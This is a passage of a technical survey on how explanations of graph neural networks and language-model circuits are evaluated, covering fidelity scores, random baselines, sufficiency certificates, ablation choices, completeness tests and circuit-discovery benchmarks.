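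On MUTAG, ProtGNN's explanations and random subgraphs both get a perfect unfaithfulness score of 0.00, although Fid− and Fid+ do show an advantage for the explanations. On BA-2Motifs, PIGNN+T's Fid+ of 0.58 is only 0.02 above random, while its Fid− is far better than random. For PIGNN+P on BaMS, all three scores are the same for explanations and random subgraphs, which suggests that this model responds to almost any fragment in the same way.

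GISST does worse than random on all three scores for BBBP. This isn't strong evidence that its explanations are harmful, because the results varied a lot between runs. Its Fid− of 0.29, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.25.

*On the Robustness of Post-hoc GNN Explainers to Label Noise* (2023) describes a metric that reaches its best values when the training labels are ambiguous. A likely reason is that a model trained on such labels gives nearly the same output for every graph, so changing the graph has little effect. Scoring a random subgraph would reveal the problem, because it would score just as well.

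The same kind of control is also useful for testing written descriptions of features, which are patterns of activity inside a language model. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a small scoring model trained to predict from a description which pieces of text activate a feature scored 0.526 on new features. Another copy, trained without descriptions, scored 0.438, or 83% as much, so most of the score didn't depend on what the descriptions contained.

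However, an explanation can beat a random subgraph and still be false. In the self-explaining model for the counting task, the green node beats a random node on both Fid− and Fid+ because the second part of the model responds to green and violet but not to red or blue. Comparing with random subgraphs shows when a score is easy to satisfy, but a test like EST is needed to find false explanations that satisfy it for other reasons.

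### Certificates for explanations of a whole class

Saha and Bandyopadhyay evaluate a different kind of explanation, a set of motifs that represents a whole class. For example, an explainer might return ten small graphs that are supposed to show what a model treats as mutagenic. Fid+ and Fid− don't work well here, because a generated motif may not occur in any real molecule and so can't be removed from one. Researchers usually run the model on each motif instead and report the probability it assigns to the class, called the class score. But explainers optimise this score directly and can reach a high value with motifs that look nothing like real graphs.

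As an alternative, Saha and Bandyopadhyay define *sufficiency risk*. Let M(G) record which motif a graph G belongs with, and let $f_c(G)$ be the model's probability for class c. Then

$$\mathrm{SR}(M) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f_c(G) - \mathbb{E}[f_c(G) \mid M(G)]\big)^2\Big]$$

where the average covers all graphs that the model places in class c. If two graphs belong with the same motif and have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the best guess from the motif alone is 0.8, and the squared error is 0.01. A low risk means that knowing the motif is nearly enough to predict the model's confidence.

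Nobody can observe how the model itself associates graphs with motifs. Saha and Bandyopadhyay therefore assign each graph to the nearest motif in the model's embedding space, where each graph is a list of numbers just before the final prediction step. If D is the distance to that motif, *coverage* is the share of graphs with D no greater than a radius r. The risk of this assignment is at most

$$L^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[D^2\,\mathbb{1}[D \le r]\big] + \tfrac{1}{4}\big(1-\mathrm{Cov}(r)\big)$$

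The constant L limits how quickly the probability can change with distance in the embedding space. The first term covers graphs close to a motif, whose probabilities can't differ much from the motif's. The second term covers the remaining graphs, and its factor of 1/4 is the largest possible variance of a number between 0 and 1.

The bound is tightest at r = 1/(2L), but coverage alone guarantees nothing there. Suppose L is 1, r is 0.5 and coverage is 80%. If every covered graph is at distance 0.5, the bound is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, which holds for any explanation. If they are all at distance 0.1, the bound falls to 0.058. The distances therefore matter as much as the coverage, but the main results include only coverage.

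Even 0.058 is a weak guarantee for a two-class model. The predicted class has a probability of at least 0.5, so its variance can't exceed 1/16 (0.0625) for any explanation.

The certificate also assumes that, once the model's own association of graphs with motifs is known, any remaining variation in the nearest-motif assignment is unrelated to the probability. This may not hold, because the assignment and the probability come from the same embedding. Suppose the model associates every graph with one motif, but half the graphs have a probability of 0.9 and lie near it, while the other half have a probability of 0.6 and lie far away. The true risk is 0.0225. The distance-based assignment separates the two halves and has a risk of 0, so a bound on its risk doesn't bound the true risk.

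Coverage can still distinguish explanations that the class score can't. For the mutagenic class of MUTAG, three explainers had class scores between 0.97 and 0.99. Coverage was 0.77 for XGNN and 0.78 for PAGE, but only 0.41 for GNNInterpreter, which produced disconnected and chemically invalid graphs. The 95% margin of error for each coverage value was 0.12 if the graphs are independent samples from the class, so GNNInterpreter's lower coverage is unlikely to be due to chance.

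Saha and Bandyopadhyay also tested deliberately bad explanations on a synthetic dataset with four classes, each defined by a motif attached to a random graph. They used the motifs as good explanations and random graphs without the motifs as bad ones. For three classes, the motifs had a higher class score and higher coverage. For the fourth, the random graphs had a higher class score but much lower coverage.

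The model seems to have learned to choose the fourth class whenever it finds no motif from the other three. If so, the supposedly bad explanations come closer to showing what the model does, and coverage gives a higher score to a motif that the prediction doesn't require. Coverage measures how closely an explanation resembles the graphs in a class, which may not be what causes the prediction. The disagreement between the two scores led Saha and Bandyopadhyay to test another type of random graph, which the model also placed in the fourth class with high confidence.

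## The same tests on circuits inside language models

Removal and keep-only tests also work when the explanation is part of the model's own computation. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, consists of attention heads, which move information between word positions, and feed-forward layers (MLPs), which process each position separately. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and later components read from it. The components are the nodes of a graph, and the connections between them are its edges. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers propose as the explanation of one behaviour.

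Even a small model has a large graph. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers, and Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges between them. Nobody knows in advance which edges produce a given behaviour. Some researchers compare against circuits that others found by hand, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) warns that these references may be unreliable. Most tests therefore switch off parts of the model (ablation) and measure the output.

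| Property | Test | Closest score for input graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Ablate everything outside the circuit | Fid− |
| Removal effect | Ablate the circuit | Fid+ |
| Completeness | Ablate the same parts in the circuit and in the full model, and compare | none of the basic scores |
| Minimality | Ablate single parts of the circuit | none of the basic scores |

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

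*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced most of these criteria, along with a circuit that became the standard test case. Given "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", the model should continue with "Anna", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues measured the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. This logit difference averaged 3.56 in GPT-2 small.

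The circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes negative name movers, which make the correct answer less likely. With the heads outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's.

Later work usually also subtracts what the model scores with everything ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

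$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is the logit difference, M is the full model and ∅ is the fully ablated model. Here is an invented example:

| What is left running | Logit difference | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.5 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 |
| The circuit | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| The circuit without its negative heads | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Everything except the circuit | 1.4 | 0.3 |

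A score of 1.2 means the circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, because it leaves out parts of the model that reduce that preference. It matches the model's behaviour no better than a circuit that scores 0.8. Fid− has the same problem, since it rewards a subgraph that makes a GNN more confident than the full graph does.

The last row gives the score on the removal test, which is ideally 0. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls this score completeness, although Wang and colleagues use that word for a much more demanding test.

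### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so deleting a connection has the same effect as setting its contribution to zero, unlike in GCNs and GATs, where deleting an edge differs from blocking its message. Researchers still have to choose which value replaces the original contribution.

Suppose one number in an attention head's output is 6 on some prompt, with 5 indicating that the next word should be a name and 1 depending on which name. Zero ablation sets the number to 0, which deletes both pieces of information. Mean ablation replaces it with the average over many prompts with other names, perhaps 5, which deletes only the information about which name. Resample ablation, also called activation patching, replaces it with the value from a single other prompt, which might be 4. This can add evidence for a different answer, as can replacing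 a node's feature with one from another graph.

Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, so they used mean ablation, averaging over sentences that contain three different names. Mean and resample ablation keep values closer to normal than zero ablation does, but they can still cause distribution shift, because values from two prompts may never have occurred together.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation, including the replacement value, whether to ablate nodes or edges, and at which word positions. Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations. When Miller and colleagues varied the choices for the indirect-object circuit, its score changed substantially:

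- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised it. With edges at specific word positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100%.
- Resampled values gave lower scores than means when the test ablated nodes.
- Ablating at every word position, instead of only where the circuit specifies, lowered it.

The order of averaging matters too. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3. Averaging the differences before dividing gives 1.65/2.05, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average 188%. On the real data, some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. An average of 87% can include many prompts on which the circuit behaves quite differently from the model, even though a circuit is supposed to explain the whole task.

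Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny transformer whose algorithm was known because it had been compiled from code. One connection carried only the positions of the words, which are the same for every input. This connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces it with an identical copy. Three search methods, all based on resampling, seemed to miss part of the known circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the reference circuit was also based on resampling.

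This supports their conclusion that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits a circuit meant to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one meant to explain only the choice between names. The choice of ablation can also determine whether a circuit seems to work at all. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tests a set of 67 heads, together with the late feed-forward layers, by ablating all other heads at one position. Replacing the ablated heads' outputs with averages from ordinary text reduced the model's margin for the right answer from 1.13 to −0.79 or lower.

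### Backup heads and completeness

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. These backup name movers mostly do something else or contribute less while the main heads work, so a removal test makes the name movers look almost unnecessary. This is the "A or B" problem again, except that the second route becomes active only after the first one fails.

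Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measured how misleading this can be. On the same task, the backups had a removal effect of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. They then held sampled sets of later components at their original values so those components couldn't compensate. The averaged effects were 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups, reversing the ranking.

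Wang and colleagues' completeness test addresses the problem by damaging the circuit and the model in the same way. For any set K of the circuit's parts, the incompleteness score is

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

where F is the average logit difference. If K is empty, this is the keep-only test. If K is the whole circuit, it compares the fully ablated model with the model minus the circuit, which is the removal test. The sets in between can reveal a missing backup. With the name movers as K, for example, a circuit without backups would lose most of its ability, while the full model would still score about 3.4.

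The 26-head circuit did well when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search for the most damaging sets found one with an incompleteness score of 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit lacked something important. Faithfulness alone did not reveal this. A simpler circuit without backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, yet random knockouts easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

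*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves that, for a model with two identical routes to its answer, measuring faithfulness doesn't show which route the model uses. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because both routes are the same size. However, setting single components to chosen values distinguishes a one-route circuit from the full model.

A circuit can pass a minimality test that removes one component at a time and still contain a smaller circuit that gives the same output. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which three components each pass along a positive input x, and the model outputs the first minus the second plus the third, which is x. Removing any one component changes the output to 0 or 2x, so all three look necessary. But the third alone also gives x, because the first two cancel.

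Wang and colleagues partly avoided this by testing each head after removing a set of others. Removing each head then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. That is a lenient threshold, especially because they could choose a different set for each head. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

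### Formal hypothesis tests

How close to 100% does a circuit have to be? Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced this judgement with statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit should outperform the model about half the time (between 40% and 60%).
- *Independence*: after removing the circuit, the remaining performance should be statistically unrelated to the original model's.
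- *Minimality*: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to two compiled circuits with known answers and four circuits that researchers had found in trained models. Three of these four are the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, the greater-than circuit, which completes a range of years, and the docstring circuit, which predicts variable names in code.

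| Test | Compiled (both) | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The equivalence test would fail a circuit that always scored 0.01 below the model, which is stricter than necessary. It is also too lenient, because it would pass a circuit that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the others. Passing either of the first two tests means only that the test didn't detect a difference, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss one.

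The minimality failures are easier to interpret. About half the edges of the greater-than circuit and 20% of the indirect-object circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, as others have done with random subgraphs for GNNs. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This is strong evidence that their faithfulness is not due to chance, although removing a random 10% of edges will usually break several important routes.

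Oddly, in their removal test on the same two circuits, ablating the whole model with resampled values did less damage than ablating only the circuit. This didn't happen with zeros. One possible reason is that resampling everything reproduces the model's output on the other prompt, while resampling only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that the removal effect alone can't establish a circuit's quality.

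### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues compare methods for finding circuits across four tasks and four language models. To avoid choosing a single circuit size, they test circuits with 0.1% to 100% of the edges and plot faithfulness against size. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The *circuit–model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better:

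$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

where $C_k$ contains a share k of the edges. CPR rewards a circuit that overshoots the model, while CMD penalises it.

The table gives results for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Exact edge patching measures the effect of resampling each edge in turn. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates these effects from gradients, and EAP-IG estimates them with Integrated Gradients. UGS learns which edges to keep. The last column instead uses a different model, which Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, and shows how well each method ranks that circuit's edges.

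| Method | CPR | CMD | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP, mean values | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| EAP, resampled values | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 1.85 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 1.82 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| UGS | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

EAP-IG (inputs) does best on average across the benchmark. Exact edge patching can have a CPR of 2.30 and a CMD of only 0.02 because the two scores are measured on different circuits. The CPR circuits contain the edges that help the answer most, while the CMD circuits contain the edges with the largest effect in either direction.

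The random scores match what the calculation gives when a circuit recovers nothing with 50% of the edges and everything with 100%. Random subgraphs of a GNN's input often do much better, so a good keep-only score is harder to get by chance for a language model circuit.

But both areas give little weight to small circuits. A method that recovered nothing with up to 1% of the edges, and everything from 2% onwards, would have a CMD of about 0.01. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 325 edges, already more than anyone could easily interpret. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore average over size on a logarithmic scale and cap faithfulness at 1. In one comparison, one method's circuits recovered nothing until they contained about 1% of the components, while another's worked from the smallest size onwards. CPR and CMD both ranked the first method higher, but the new score ranked the second higher (0.76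 against 0.59).

Here too, a search method scores better when it uses the same kind of ablation as the test. The benchmark ablates with resampled values, and EAP does far better on CMD when it searches with resampled values than with means (0.03 against 0.29). Measured against the known circuit, the version with means does slightly better. The models differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives little reason to think that the better CMD score reflects a better account of the mechanism.

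The benchmark has no removal score for the ordinary models. Mueller and colleagues argue that damaging a few important parts can ruin performance, so a large drop doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Vaidyanathan and colleagues do score removal, but they subtract the average damage to other tasks. On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on removal for four of five tasks. On three tasks, though, its score after the subtraction was negative, meaning that removing the circuit hurt other tasks more on average than the task it was supposed to explain.

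In a 2025 competition based on the benchmark, three teams improved on these results by combining methods and regularising the search (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Two analysts can find different circuits for the same task, and recent studies disagree about how much this matters. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for the task of copying a word from earlier in a sequence, varying how common the words were. The circuits contained different edges, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

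They also found that keeping every outgoing edge of the components involved, rather than only the selected edges, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Many studies do this, so they test a larger circuit than the one in the explanation.

Mahale varied the method instead of the words, running 15,840 combinations of published settings on the indirect-object task. Fewer than half produced a circuit. He converted each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Among the combinations that produced a circuit, 73.2% of pairs led to different statements. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers.

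The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%, partly because the circuits differed in size. About a third had 10 edges and another third had 5,000 or more, so the overlap between a circuit from the first group and one from the second can't exceed 0.2%. Among pairs of the same size, 27.1% still disagreed when size was left out of the statement, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain information, but not enough for a filing that another analyst could reproduce.

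The two studies may not conflict. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the ablation fixed, while Mahale changed it along with the score and the search method. If the ablation partly defines the task, some of Mahale's circuits were found for different tasks, so there is no reason to expect them to agree.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph explains a single prediction in terms of features, which are patterns of activity that often have a recognisable meaning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how researchers build one. They replace each feed-forward layer with a transcoder, a network that approximates the layer's output using a small number of active features. They add an error term for the transcoder's approximation error, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation fixed. The graph shows how much each word, feature and error term contributes to later features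 and to the output.

The resulting replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, however poor the features are, because the error terms add back whatever the features miss. A matching output is therefore no evidence for the explanation, just as a perfect Fid− is no evidence for an explanation that contains the whole graph.

Researchers instead measure how much of the graph depends on error terms. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses two such scores on graphs from 300 conversations. *Completeness*, in another sense of the word, is the share of each node's input that comes from features or words, averaged over nodes with more weight for those that influence the output more. *Replacement* is the share of paths from the input to the output that pass only through features. If every node gets 20% of its input from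 errors, completeness is 0.80, but only 51% of three-step paths avoid errors (0.8³).

Neither score involves changing something and observing the effect on the original model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore treats the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, and separately checks whether a model with transcoders in place of its feed-forward layers makes the same predictions. It argues that changes to this substitute model should also have the same effects as changes to the original.

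*DifFRACT* (2026) runs a similar check on an image generator, replacing all 32 feed-forward layers and using no error terms. The images kept their overall composition and style but differed in textures and small objects. A graph built from those features could explain where an object appears and still be wrong about its surface.
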